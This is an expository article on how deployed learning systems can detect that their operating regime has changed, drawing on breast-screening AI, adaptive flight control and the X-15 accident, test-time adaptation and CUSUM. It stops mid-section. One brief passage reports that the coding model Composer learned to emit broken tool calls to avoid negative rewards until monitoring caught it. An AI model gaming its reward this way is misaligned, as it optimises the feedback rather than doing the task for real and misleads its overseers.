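# Detecting That a Deployed Learning System's Operating Regime Has Changed

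## Operating regimes and why an adapting system must know when they change

A learning system is software whose behaviour comes from data instead of hand-written rules. Many learning systems keep learning after release, so unlike fixed programs, they need to distinguish between the causes of their prediction errors. An error may come from chance, a faulty instrument, damage to the system or a real change in the world, and further learning is the right response to only some of these. Statisticians, machine-learning researchers and control engineers have studied this problem under names such as change-point detection, concept drift and fault diagnosis.

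In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and software could replace one of them. The software scores each set of images for the likelihood of cancer and recommends calling the woman back when the score passes a fixed threshold. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's system on the records of 115,973 women. It recalled 6.3% of the women whose images came from an older X-ray machine and 10.9% of those whose images came from the same manufacturer's newer model. A clinic that replaced the older machine with the newer one could see recalls jump with no change in how many women had cancer. Recalls can also jump without a new machine. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, describe an earlier study in which a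 software upgrade changed the sharpness of the images so slightly that a person could hardly see it, and the AI began recalling about four times as many cases.

An *operating regime* is a period in which the process producing a system's inputs, outcomes and responses to its actions stays the same in the respects that matter for its task. The *change point* is the time at which one regime gives way to another, here the day of the upgrade. The definition is limited to the respects that matter because something in a hospital changes every day. What matters also depends on the system. The upgrade began a new regime for the software but hardly changed the regime for the radiologists. A system can also operate under several regimes at once. Mackenzie and colleagues collected the settings of 498 British mammography systems and found seven models, each with between two and seven versions of its workstation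 software in use. A change point on one machine could easily go unnoticed in the national average.

*Adaptation* is any update, after deployment, to a system's parameters, memory or choice of controller (the rule that turns observations into actions) in response to what the system observes. It can be as small as changing one number. Kelly and colleagues ran breast-screening software at two London services, with no effect on patients, and began with a threshold based on data from 2016. The software recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. It ranked cancers above healthy breasts as well as it had on the old data. After about two weeks the researchers changed the threshold, and the software's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The first human reader now recalled 4.7% of women at both services, so the change had removed most of the software's excess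 recalls at the first service but only about a quarter at the second.

People made that adjustment, but other systems update with much less supervision. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an agent whose model never changes but which stores rules, each pairing a customer's behaviour with a response, and consults them in later conversations. The coding model Composer is itself retrained on live user interactions, with a new version every five hours according to a summary on the developer news site daily.dev. Frequent updating does not show that a system can detect change, however. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about memory tests, arguing that success at writing and recalling a new fact is no evidence that an agent detected an unannounced change while acting.

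### What can change, and how fast

Write x for a system's inputs and y for the correct output. Under *covariate shift* the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relation between input and correct output, P(y | x), stays put. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, give the example of a car detector that learned from sunny days and then meets snow. A car is still a car. Under *concept shift* the relation itself changes, so that the old answer to the same input is now wrong. COVID-19 did this to hospital software that watches for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection: fever had been a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, and suddenly many feverish patients had a virus instead. (Much of the literature says "concept drift", sometimes for a change in the relation alone and sometimes for any change in the data.)

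A system's sensors and actuators can change even when its environment stays the same. Sensors include cameras and thermometers, but also the software that assembles a model's inputs, such as a database query that counts a customer's visits. Actuators are the parts a system uses to act, such as a motor, a valve or, for a software agent, the tools it calls. If a robot's motor weakens, the same command moves the arm less far, and a learner that receives only the arm's position may infer that the load is heavier.

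The feedback a system learns from can also be wrong, and a system that keeps learning from it will get better at the wrong thing. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed reinforcement learning should never stop, notes that the reward can change with regulations, safety constraints or the priorities of the people in charge, even while the environment behaves as before. Feedback can also be faulty from the start. According to daily.dev, Cursor's model Composer learned to produce broken tool calls because these avoided negative rewards. Cursor reports that it caught an unwanted behaviour through monitoring and modified the reward function.

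Finally, the system itself may change through damage or an update from its supplier. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, points out that many parts of a deployed chatbot can shift: the mix of prompts, the model, the documents it retrieves, its tools and its refusal policy.

These categories overlap more than their names suggest, because P(y | x) describes the recorded data, not the process that produced it. Barboza and colleagues imagine a treatment that doctors give mostly to very sick patients, who are also less likely to recover. If the typical severity of the disease changes, the observed link between treatment and recovery changes too, even though the treatment's effect on patients of a given severity stays the same. Without records of severity, observational data alone cannot establish that this effect is unchanged.

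Changes also differ in how they unfold over time. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines a drift by its start and end, with the time between them as its width. An *abrupt* change has zero width. In a *gradual* change, the old and new regimes coexist, with more and more observations coming from the new one. The framework uses a separate term, *incremental*, for a single process that shifts continuously. A *recurring* change brings back a regime the system has seen before. *When to Retrain* (2026) gives the examples of a fraud pattern that changes overnight, tastes that shift over weeks, and the alternation of weekdays and weekends.

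The same event can cause an abrupt change in some data and a gradual change in others. If a screening service upgrades its machines one by one, the data from each machine change abruptly, while the pooled data change gradually over months. Recurring change matters because a system can discard knowledge it will need again. For example, one that overwrites its weekday knowledge every Saturday has to relearn it on Monday.

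### One error, several explanations

*Specifying the timescale of early life unpredictability*, a psychology paper, uses commuting to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Ordinary traffic makes travel times vary from day to day around a constant average, so it makes sense to average over many days and change little. If roadworks close the usual route, the average itself changes and past journeys become a poor guide. The first time a thirty-minute commute takes fifty, a driver can't tell from the travel time alone which has happened.

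Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning*, put this in mathematical form using the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. After each outcome the learner computes

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate),

where the learning rate α is

α = (w + v) / (w + v + s).

Here w is the learner's current uncertainty about the quantity, v is the *volatility* (how much the true value moves between observations), and s is the *stochasticity* (how much each measurement scatters around the true value). All three are variances.

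Two equally surprising errors can call for different adjustments. Suppose w = 1. If the true value moves little and the measurements scatter a lot, with v = 1 and s = 8, the learning rate is 2/10, or 0.2. If the true value moves a lot and the measurements scatter little, with v = 7 and s = 2, the rate is 8/10, or 0.8. The total variance of the next outcome is 10 in both cases, so an error of 5 is equally surprising, but the correct adjustment is 1 in the first case and 4 in the second.

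A run of observations can help separate volatility from stochasticity, or noise. Piray and Daw show that volatility makes successive outcomes more alike, while noise makes them less alike. A learner that estimates both can use this pattern to judge how much each contributes. A learner that cannot represent noise treats it as change, and in the simulations of *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* it learns faster when noise rises, although it should learn more slowly. A learner that cannot represent change makes the opposite error and learns more slowly as the world becomes less stable. People are prone to the first error. Participants in the experiment of *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* adjusted well to real volatility but mistook added noise for more volatility, learned too fast and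 made worse choices.

The Kalman filter allows for only two explanations of an unexpected measurement, noise and change. In a deployed system there are at least two others, one of which is a faulty sensor. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls, customers may have lost interest, in which case more of them will leave and the model may need retraining. Or a failed database join may have filled the activity counts of happy customers with zeros. The recorded inputs can look the same in both cases. Retraining on the false zeros would teach the model that inactive customers tend to stay, which would be wrong once an engineer fixed the join.

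The other explanation is that the model was always poor and a new case has exposed it. Learning does help here, but the old data are still valid because the world hasn't changed, so the system should add to them. After a real change in the world, some of the old data mislead, and the system may have to discount them. A system that mistakes a poor model for a change in the world throws away good data.

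### The monitoring loop and its four errors

Most methods for sorting out these possibilities follow the same loop. The system or its operators observe each interaction and reduce it to a score, such as an error, a recall decision or a user's correction. They combine recent scores into a statistic W and raise an alarm when W first exceeds a threshold b. They choose b by studying how W behaves against a *baseline*, the data or model that represents normal conditions. An alarm shows only that the scores no longer look normal. The system or its operators must then isolate the cause by working out which component or relation has changed, and respond. Xie's list of responses includes recalibration, human review, a fallback to a simpler mode and suspension of a feature.

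The loop can fail in four ways. It can raise a *false alarm* when nothing has changed, or *miss a change* altogether. It can raise a *late alarm*, after the system has made many bad decisions or learned from bad data. It can also make a *wrong diagnosis*, detecting a real change but attributing it to the wrong cause.

Lowering a detector's alarm threshold makes it detect changes sooner but also raises more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the average of a noisy signal shifts at observation 500 by a tenth of its standard deviation, far too little to see on a plot. With the threshold at 2, the alarm comes 60 observations after the change. Halving the threshold would shorten that delay, but it also causes a false alarm at observation 112. Designers describe the trade-off with two numbers, the average run length (the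 expected number of observations before a false alarm) and the detection delay.

People can supply the signal that a system needs attention, as they did with the sepsis software. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused its sepsis model's alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization, because nurses had reported getting too many. The pause may have come late, and the cause of the problem remained unclear. The model might have deteriorated as the mix of patients changed. But many of these patients were gravely ill, so the alerts may have been accurate, and the study acknowledges that even accurate alerts can disrupt a ward short of resources. A better model would help if the old one had deteriorated, but it would do little about a shortage of resources.

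A wrong diagnosis can be worse than no diagnosis. Leest and colleagues tested this on their subscriber model by estimating its F1 score without access to the true outcomes. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed leavers and false predictions of leaving. One estimation method assumes that the population has changed. Its average error was 0.01 when that was true, but 0.16 when the real cause was a failed join. Assuming that performance had not changed gave an error of only 0.09 for the failed join. A method built on the opposite assumption had an error of 0.05 for the failed join and 0.41 when customers' behaviour had changed.

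Medical imaging has the same difficulty. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that automatic corrections for a change in how a hospital acquires its images fail when the real change is in prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. Several things can also change together in a live deployment. Kelly and colleagues found that between 2016 and their trial, the machines had changed, the human readers had become more specific (they recalled fewer healthy women), and the mix of cases had shifted.

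### Measuring the evidence for a change

Most of the statistics used in the middle of the loop rely on three ideas from probability. The *null hypothesis* is the claim that the data still follow the baseline. A false alarm occurs when a test rejects this claim though it is true, and a missed change occurs when the test fails to reject it though it is false.

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly an observation favours change. It is the probability of the observation if the change has happened, divided by its probability if it has not. Suppose, using Kelly and colleagues' two recall rates, that a clinic's software recalls 6.3% of women in the old regime and 10.9% in the new one. A recall then has a likelihood ratio of 0.109/0.063, about 1.73, and counts in favour of a change. A non-recall has a ratio of 0.891/0.937, about 0.95, and counts slightly against. If the cases are independent,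 statisticians can multiply the ratios to combine the evidence. They usually take logarithms so that they can add instead. Each recall then adds 0.55 to the running total and each non-recall subtracts 0.05.

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is the average speed at which this evidence builds up. For a baseline distribution f₀ and a changed distribution f₁ it is

D(f₁‖f₀) = the average of log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) when the data come from f₁.

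The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. As Xie and colleagues explain, the log-likelihood ratio averages D(f₁‖f₀) after the change and −D(f₀‖f₁) before it, so the total tends to drift down in the old regime and up in the new one. For the clinic, the average is about +0.015 per woman after the change and −0.013 before it. The sizes differ because the divergence is not symmetric. Evidence of 20 to 1 in favour of a change corresponds to a total of about 3, since the total is a logarithm, and takes roughly 200 women to accumulate at 0.015 per woman. A subtler change has a smaller divergence and takes longer to show with any detector.

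That figure of 200 is optimistic because it assumes that the clinic knows both recall rates in advance and that nothing else changes them. Kelly and colleagues found that the women who came for screening varied substantially from week to week, enough to make drift hard to detect. A null hypothesis that fixes the recall rate at exactly 6.3% may therefore be false in an ordinary week.

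## What fails when a system adapts without a reliable sign of change

Many adaptive systems have no monitoring loop and update on every error, whatever its cause. Control engineers have built such systems since the 1950s and have worked out in detail how these systems fail.

### A controller that tunes itself

Aircraft gave engineers the motive. Controller settings that suit an aircraft at one speed and altitude may suit it badly at another. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, describe an early answer from 1958, which became known as the MIT rule. An ordinary feedback controller flies the aircraft, and a second, outer loop adjusts one of that controller's parameters, θ. The outer loop compares the measured output y, such as the rate of roll, with a reference output yₘ, which is the response the designers want. The error is e = y −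 yₘ, and the rule is

dθ/dt = −k × e × ∂e/∂θ.

Here k sets the speed of adaptation, and ∂e/∂θ is how much the error e changes when θ changes. If the aircraft rolls too slowly, e is negative. If a larger θ would make it roll faster, ∂e/∂θ is positive. The right-hand side is then positive, so θ rises. This is gradient descent on the squared error, which is also used to train neural networks, but here it runs during flight.

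The equation does not include the cause of the error, so a gust that slows the roll for a second and damage that slows it permanently both raise θ. The rule also works badly when adjustments take time to show their effect. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that too much lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter can make the system unstable. Someone in the shower makes a similar mistake when they keep turning up the hot tap because the warm water takes ten seconds to arrive.

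In the following two decades, researchers found update rules that they could prove stable. They used Lyapunov's method, which looks for an energy-like quantity that combines the output error with the parameter error and can never increase. But the proofs assumed that the designer had the right equations for the *plant* (the system under control) and lacked only some of the numbers in them.

### Small disturbances and large drift

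Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, shows with a few lines of algebra how a disturbance of any size can defeat such a system. Suppose the plant's output is

y = wθ* + d,

where w is a known input, θ* is the true parameter and d is a small unknown disturbance. An estimator predicts wθ and adjusts θ to shrink its estimation error, which is

wθ − y = w(θ − θ*) − d.

Suppose the true parameter is 2, the input is only 0.01, and a disturbance adds a constant 0.03. The measured output is then 0.05, exactly what a plant with a parameter of 5 and no disturbance would produce. The estimate therefore drifts from 2 to 5, and the error, which is the estimator's only measure of accuracy, falls to zero. Then the disturbance stops and the input rises to 10. The estimator predicts 50, the plant produces 20, and the error jumps to 30.

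Engineers call such a jump a *burst*. Its size depends on how far the parameter has drifted and how strong the new input is, and hardly at all on the disturbance. A disturbance of 0.003 would have done the same harm if the input had been 0.001. Tsakalis proves that, for a wide class of algorithms, some combination of inputs and disturbances can lead the estimate to any wrong value, however tight the limit on the disturbance.

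With two or more parameters, drift can happen even when the inputs are strong. Suppose y = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂, where the true parameters θ₁ and θ₂ are both 1 and the inputs w₁ and w₂ are always equal. The data then determine only the sum of the parameters. The pair (5, −3) fits as well as (1, 1), and small disturbances can push the estimate from one to the other with no lasting rise in the error. If the inputs later become 1 and −1, the true output is 0, but an estimate of (5, −3) gives a prediction of 8.

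The condition that rules this out is *persistent excitation*: inputs varied enough for the data to determine every parameter the system is estimating. Formally, there must be a window length T and a positive number δ such that, from some time onwards,

∫ w(τ)w(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ δI

over every window from t to t + T. Here w is the list of inputs and I is the identity matrix. The inequality means that in each window the inputs carry at least δ of energy in every direction in which the parameters could be wrong. Two equal inputs fail the test because they carry no energy in the direction (1, −1). The constant input of 0.01 in the first example passes it, but only with a tiny δ. So passing is not enough. The excitation must also be strong compared with the disturbances.

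Drift does more damage when the estimate is also used to control the plant. Tsakalis simulates a plant whose output changes at a rate equal to the control signal plus a disturbance, dy/dt = u + d. The controller is u = θ₁r + θ₂y, where r is the command. The correct settings are θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −1, which make the controller pull the output back when it strays. For 85 time units the command stays small, and a disturbance of −5y, never larger than 0.5, also pulls the output back. This pull is stronger than the correct controller's, so the update rule weakens the controller's own pull and then reverses it, until θ₂ is near +4. That setting is correct while the disturbance lasts, since 4y − 5y = −y.

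Tsakalis then removes the disturbance and raises the command. This leaves the loop dy/dt = r + 4y, which pushes the output away from zero and would multiply it by about 55 in one time unit. The output bursts, and the large errors carry much information and pull the parameter back. After 15 time units the quiet phase returns and the drift begins again. The bursts did not die out over repeated cycles.

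### Rohrs's counterexample

The designer in that simulation had the right equations. In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) also dropped this assumption and found that disturbances of a few millionths caused instability. They tested algorithms that other researchers had recently proved stable.

The controller simulated by Rohrs and colleagues assumes a simple plant, dy/dt = −y + 2u. The simulated plant also has some fast dynamics, which delay its response to slow signals by about 0.13 seconds. Engineers routinely leave such dynamics out of their models, and Rohrs and colleagues argue that every physical plant has some. The controller is u = kᵣr + k_y y, with k_y starting at −0.65. In the simple plant, making k_y more negative always makes the output settle faster, without limit. The full plant becomes unstable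 when k_y falls below about −17, according to a standard stability calculation. The corrections then arrive so late that they reinforce the error, and the output oscillates more and more widely.

A tiny disturbance can carry k_y that far because it enters the update rule twice. The rule accumulates the product of the error e and a measured signal w. If something corrupts the measurement of the output, the corruption appears in e, which the controller computes from that measurement, and also in w, which contains it. Suppose e = a sin ωt and w = b + c sin ωt. Their product contains ac sin² ωt, which is never negative if a and c have the same sign, and which averages ac/2. With the adaptation speed set to 1, the size of the accumulated change is therefore

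½act + terms that only oscillate.

One would expect a disturbance that averages zero to cancel out. It does not, because the rule multiplies it by itself.

In one simulation, the command was a constant 0.3 and the disturbance was a sine wave with an amplitude of eight millionths. The output error appeared to settle at a small, steady level, but k_y kept growing until the loop became unstable. The same happened with no command and a constant disturbance of three millionths. The system failed faster when Rohrs and colleagues applied a command at 16.1 radians per second, the frequency at which the plant's delay reverses the effect of a correction. It became violently unstable while its parameters were still at values that would have been safe if held fixed. With a similar command at 8 radians per second, the system settled.

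Rohrs and colleagues concluded that none of these algorithms was fit for practical use. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control. That attempt failed, but the criticism was correct for the algorithms of the time. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, researchers responded over the next decade in two broad ways, by requiring persistent excitation and by changing the update rule.

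### What the remedies give up

The first reply requires deliberately disturbing the plant, and a pilot may not want an aircraft that wobbles to improve its estimates. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace this conflict to the Soviet engineer Feldbaum, who argued in 1960 that a good controller must both probe the system to learn about it and act cautiously to keep it stable, though too much of either interferes with the other. Machine-learning researchers call the same conflict exploration versus exploitation.

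A *dead zone* avoids the shaking by changing the update rule so that adaptation switches off whenever the error is smaller than a threshold. In the one-parameter example, the disturbance produced an error of 0.03 when the estimate was still correct, so a threshold of 0.04 would have left the estimate at 2 and prevented the burst. In Tsakalis's simulated control loop, the disturbance could reach 0.5. A dead zone of 0.6 greatly reduced the bursts, but the controller stopped learning while it was still imperfect, and its error during large commands peaked at close to 2.

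*Leakage* adds a term −σ(θ − θ₀) to the update, which pulls the parameter towards a prior guess θ₀. It resembles the regularisation that keeps a machine-learning model's weights small. Informative data outweigh this pull, but when the data are poor the estimate settles near θ₀, so its accuracy depends on the guess. In the same example, with an adaptation speed of 1 and σ = 0.01, the estimate drifts only to 2.03 if θ₀ is 2. If θ₀ is 0, the estimate sinks to about 0.05, so leakage only replaces an error of 3 with an error of nearly 2.

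*Projection* keeps the parameter inside a range that the designer believes to contain the true value. This stops the estimate from growing without bound, but the burst can still be as large as the range allows. Tsakalis's controller already used projection, with θ₂ confined between −4 and 4, and half of that range makes the loop unstable. Tsakalis therefore tried shrinking the range during operation by ruling out values inconsistent with the measurements. This worked best of the methods in the simulation. It worked better when the simulation began with the drift phase, because the first big burst ruled out most of the bad values. When the simulation began with the large commands, the range stayed wider because there was no such burst, and later errors were smaller but more persistent.

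A designer can also stop updating the estimate while the inputs vary too little to provide information about the plant. This protects the estimate from disturbances, but the estimate will not reflect any change in the plant during the pause.

That last problem affects the dead zone as well. Suppose the one-parameter example had no disturbance and the true parameter really moved from 2 to 5. The error would again be 0.03. A dead zone of 0.04 would ignore it, and when the input rose to 10, the estimator would predict 20 while the plant produced 50. This burst is the same size as the earlier one, but in the opposite direction. Tsakalis proves more generally that if the true parameters can move, then without a condition on the excitation, the worst-case error depends on how wide their range is, however slowly they move. The remedies make a system less likely to mistake noise for change, but some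 do so by making it less responsive to change.

### The X-15-3 accident

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams died when the X-15-3, an experimental rocket plane, broke up while descending from the edge of space. It was the only one of the three X-15s with an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96. NASA re-examined the accident almost fifty years later, and Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) reported in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* that it was still the only flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with such a controller.

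The X-15-3's MH-96 controller compared the aircraft's rates of rotation with the desired rates, multiplied the difference by a gain, and moved the control surfaces accordingly. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reconstruct how it set the gain. A filter picked out the part of the controller's output near half a cycle per second, where instability was likely to appear. The controller lowered the gain when the oscillation there exceeded a set level and raised it otherwise. This kept the gain as high as stability seemed to allow, and pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the other two X-15s.

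This rule raised the gain whenever the data were quiet and lowered it in response to oscillation, whatever the source. Flight tests of self-adaptive systems showed that a pilot's own commands and other stray inputs could lower the gain at bad moments. The MH-96 also tended to fall into a *limit cycle*, a self-sustaining oscillation of the control surfaces, near its maximum gain.

Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight almost second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment on the wingtip began to arc. Management had not required anyone to test the equipment under flight conditions. The arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams soon reported that the warning lights for the flight computer and instruments had come on. He then rocked the wings, as planned.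 The aircraft banked further than it should have, and its nose began to drift slowly to the right.

By then Adams had switched the main attitude display to a second mode, which pilots used only occasionally, for precise pointing. Just past the top of the climb, he took direct control of the small thrusters that steer the aircraft where the air is too thin for its control surfaces. The evidence suggests that he responded to the display as though it were still in its normal mode, and forgot to disengage the MH-96. The yaw error remained, and less than a minute later Adams reported a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns, upside down and diving. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 went into a limit cycle and drove the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

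Dydek and colleagues attributed the crash mainly to the adaptive controller. In a simulation of the aircraft and the MH-96, they cut the effectiveness of one of the combined pitch-and-roll surfaces by 80% at 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the peak, spun and went into a limit cycle, much as the real one had. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, the simulated aircraft completed its manoeuvre. They concluded that every X-15 flight would have been safe with such a controller. In their more cautious journal article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) ask how the controller and the aircraft's dynamics might have led to the crash.

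Later analyses trace the start of the accident to an electrical fault. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) uses reconstructed flight data and a simulation of the controller, and describes electrical, control and instrument failures that affected both the aircraft's motion and the pilot's decisions. Barshi and colleagues hold that arcing started the accident and that neither the aircraft's design nor ground control alerted Adams to the danger. NASA's short article *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* also names the electrical fault as the initiating event and says that the control system contributed. Barshi and colleagues still attribute the destruction of the aircraft to the MH-96 controller's limit cycle, and think that disengaging the controller would probably have prevented it.

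The dispute is mostly about how the accident began, and the later accounts have better evidence on that point. Dydek and colleagues worked from the radio transcript and had no recorded data from the crash. They assumed the 80% loss of effectiveness, suggesting that the electrical disturbance could have caused it. This assumption favoured their own controller, whose equations include a term for this kind of loss. A controller that adapts well to a weakened control surface may adapt badly to a false measurement, and their simulation did not test how a better controller would perform if an electrical fault were corrupting the aircraft's data or the pilot were misreading a display.

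Ground radar provided an independent check on the aircraft's data, since the aircraft's electrical fault could not have affected the radar. From the moment the arcing began, the altitude and velocity that the aircraft transmitted disagreed with the radar, and a controller on the ground noticed. Yet the flight controller kept assuring Adams that the flight looked "real good". Barshi and colleagues judge that Adams could very likely have recovered if ground control had called off the mission when these signs appeared.

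### Models that learn from their own predictions

The X-15's controller could at least measure how the aircraft moved, but some machine-learning systems adapt without measuring whether their predictions are correct. In *test-time adaptation*, engineers update a deployed model on unlabelled inputs, usually by making its predictions more confident or more consistent. An image classifier trained on clear photographs can adapt to foggy ones this way, without labels for the foggy images.

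The best-known method, TENT, reduces the *entropy* of the model's predictions. Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is, from zero when the model is certain to a maximum when it rates all answers equally likely. TENT changes only a small set of parameters, the scales and shifts the network applies to its internal signals after normalising them.

A classifier with two classes is enough to show why this can work and why it can fail. Suppose it gives each picture a score z and turns the score into a probability of "cat", p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A positive score means cat and a negative one means dog. The entropy is

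H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

and its slope is dH/dz = −z p(1 − p). A small step that lowers the entropy therefore changes the score in proportion to

z p(1 − p).

Positive scores go up and negative scores go down. The correct label does not appear anywhere.

Suppose now that the classifier can adjust only one number, an offset added to every score. In clear weather cats score +2 and dogs −2, which makes the classifier 88% confident in each case. Fog adds 0.5 to every score, so cats score +2.5 and dogs −1.5. In an even mix of cats and dogs, each cat picture raises the offset by 0.175 times the step size, and each dog picture lowers it by 0.224 times the step size. The offset therefore falls until it cancels the effect of the fog, and the classifier needs no labels to make this correction.

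If thicker fog brings the scores down to +1 and −1, the classifier is only 73% confident. Suppose a slight shift of 0.2 then moves cats to +1.2 and dogs to −0.8. The cat pictures push the scores up by 0.213, while the dog pictures push them down by only 0.171, so the shift grows. This widens the imbalance, and eventually the classifier calls every picture a cat. By the time the total shift reaches 3, average confidence has risen from 73% to 93% and accuracy has fallen from 100% to 50%. In this toy model, adaptation corrects small shifts when typical confidence is above about 82% and amplifies them toward collapse when it is lower.

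A long run of similar pictures can do the same damage in clear weather. If the classifier again starts with scores of +2 for cats and −2 for dogs but sees only cats, every picture pushes the offset up and no dogs push it down. With a step size of 0.01, about 1,600 cats in a row raise the offset by 2. Every prediction is correct during this run, and confidence climbs from 88% to 98%. When the dogs come back, their scores are near zero, and the cats keep pushing the offset up. Soon the classifier calls the dogs cats as well. As with the quiet input in adaptive control, a stream of cats contains no information about where the boundary with dogs should be, so the boundary can drift without causing an error.

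Real networks have many more parameters and usually many more classes, so the details differ. But *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) reports the same two conditions for trouble, severe shifts and prolonged adaptation. According to the paper, the literature documents a range of persistent cases in which a model collapses entirely and its accuracy falls to nearly zero. This could happen if the model ends up giving every input the same answer, which would be right 0.1% of the time with a thousand equally common classes.

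Schirmer and colleagues add that these failures are often silent. In Tsakalis's loop, the drift ended in a burst, which produced the errors that corrected it. Entropy minimisation has no such correction, because a collapsed model gives confident answers and so has the low entropy that the updates aim for. Schirmer and colleagues conclude that test-time adaptation can keep a model usable only for a while, and they pair it with a separate monitor of the model's risk.

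### When a false alarm throws away good knowledge

The systems described so far adapted too readily to small or uninformative signals. An obvious response is to keep one model for as long as the regime lasts and start a new one when it ends. This matters in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards which actions to take, because the agent may spend a long time in one environment and then move to another.

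A single model handles changes in regime badly. *Detecting Changes and Avoiding Catastrophic Forgetting in Dynamic Partially Observable Environments* (2020) gives the example of a system in which state A always leads to state B, until the rules change and A always leads to C. A model that learns slowly ends up giving B and C a probability of one half each, which matches the average over time but is wrong under either set of rules. A model that learns quickly gets C right but forgets B, and has to relearn it if the old rules return. Some learning methods avoid this dilemma by assuming that each change of task is announced. Without an announcement, the agent has to detect the change from its own observations.

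Change detection brings false alarms, which can make a system discard an accurate model. Suppose that A leads to B nine times in ten and to C otherwise, and that this never changes. After 1,000 visits to A, an agent can estimate the probability of B to within about one percentage point. Suppose also that the agent discards its model and starts again whenever C follows A three times in a row. This happens by chance once in about 1,110 visits on average (the rule's average run length), so the agent will often throw away the results of hundreds of visits when nothing has changed. If it builds its new model from the three observations that triggered the alarm, it will begin by predicting C with certainty.

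The agent may then never correct its mistake. If its goal is to reach B, it now has no reason to go to A, and if it stays away it will never see that A usually leads to B. An agent that had ignored the three Cs would have kept visiting A and collecting evidence. Here the wrong update causes the lack of excitation, rather than resulting from it.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the agent does with its old knowledge. The 2020 paper's method keeps a separate model for each environment, compares each model's predicted frequencies with those in a recent window of data, and trains only the model that fits. A false alarm would then leave the old model intact, so the agent could switch back to it. But the agent could still assign some data to the wrong model, or split one environment's records between two models that each learn more slowly.

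### Agents that store what they learn

Language-model agents that learn from use can make both kinds of mistake. Cursor's coding model learned to produce broken tool calls because its feedback was faulty and the training process updated the model as if the feedback were sound. No change in the outside world caused the error. This is one company's account of one model, and it does not show how common such errors are.

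Agents can also write down lessons as text and consult them later, as the customer-service agent in *Learning on the Job* does. If an outage makes an agent's booking tool fail for an hour, and the agent records that the tool rejects bookings for groups, it may stop using the tool for groups and never find out that the outage is over. Unlike an old measurement in the previous section's Kalman filter, which loses influence with each new one, a written rule keeps its full influence until something revises or deletes it, and an agent that follows the rule will not produce the evidence against it.

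### The same mistake in different systems

All these systems updated on a signal that had more than one possible cause, but their rules allowed for only one. In the one-parameter example, an error of 0.03 could come from a disturbance or from a real change in the plant, and the estimator had no term for the disturbance. The MH-96 raised its gain whenever its filter detected little oscillation, whatever the reason. Entropy minimisation uses an even less informative signal, since a low-entropy prediction may be right or wrong. The agent that started again after three Cs treated them as a sign of change because its rule did not allow for bad luck.

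The failures differ most in whether they correct themselves. A burst in an adaptive controller is dangerous but hard to miss, and it produces the data that the estimator lacked, so a controller that survives the burst can learn from it. A collapsed classifier and an agent that avoids a good route cannot correct themselves, because their own updates have removed the signal they would need. They need information from outside the update rule, such as a few labelled images for the classifier or an occasional trip along the avoided route for the agent. On the X-15, ground radar provided that information for about three minutes before the spin.

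## Detecting a change when normal data can be modelled

A separate monitor can supply the signal that the systems in the previous section lacked. It compares each observation with a fixed description of normal data and takes no part in the learning, so the system's own updates cannot corrupt that description. The oldest such monitor is Walter Shewhart's factory control chart, which raises an alarm when a measurement falls outside set limits, usually three standard deviations from the normal average. It catches large jumps at once, but a small lasting shift can continue for a long time before any measurement crosses a limit. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive measurements instead, a method called the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM. Statisticians still judge newer methods against it.

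### Page's cumulative sum

Let f₀ be the distribution of normal data and f₁ the distribution after a change. The running total of the log-likelihood ratios, log f₁(x)/f₀(x), tends to fall before the change and rise after it. On its own it makes a poor alarm, because after a long normal period it lies far below zero and has to climb all the way back. Page's solution is to measure how far the total has risen above its lowest point so far. This height can never be negative, and a computer can update it one observation at a time:

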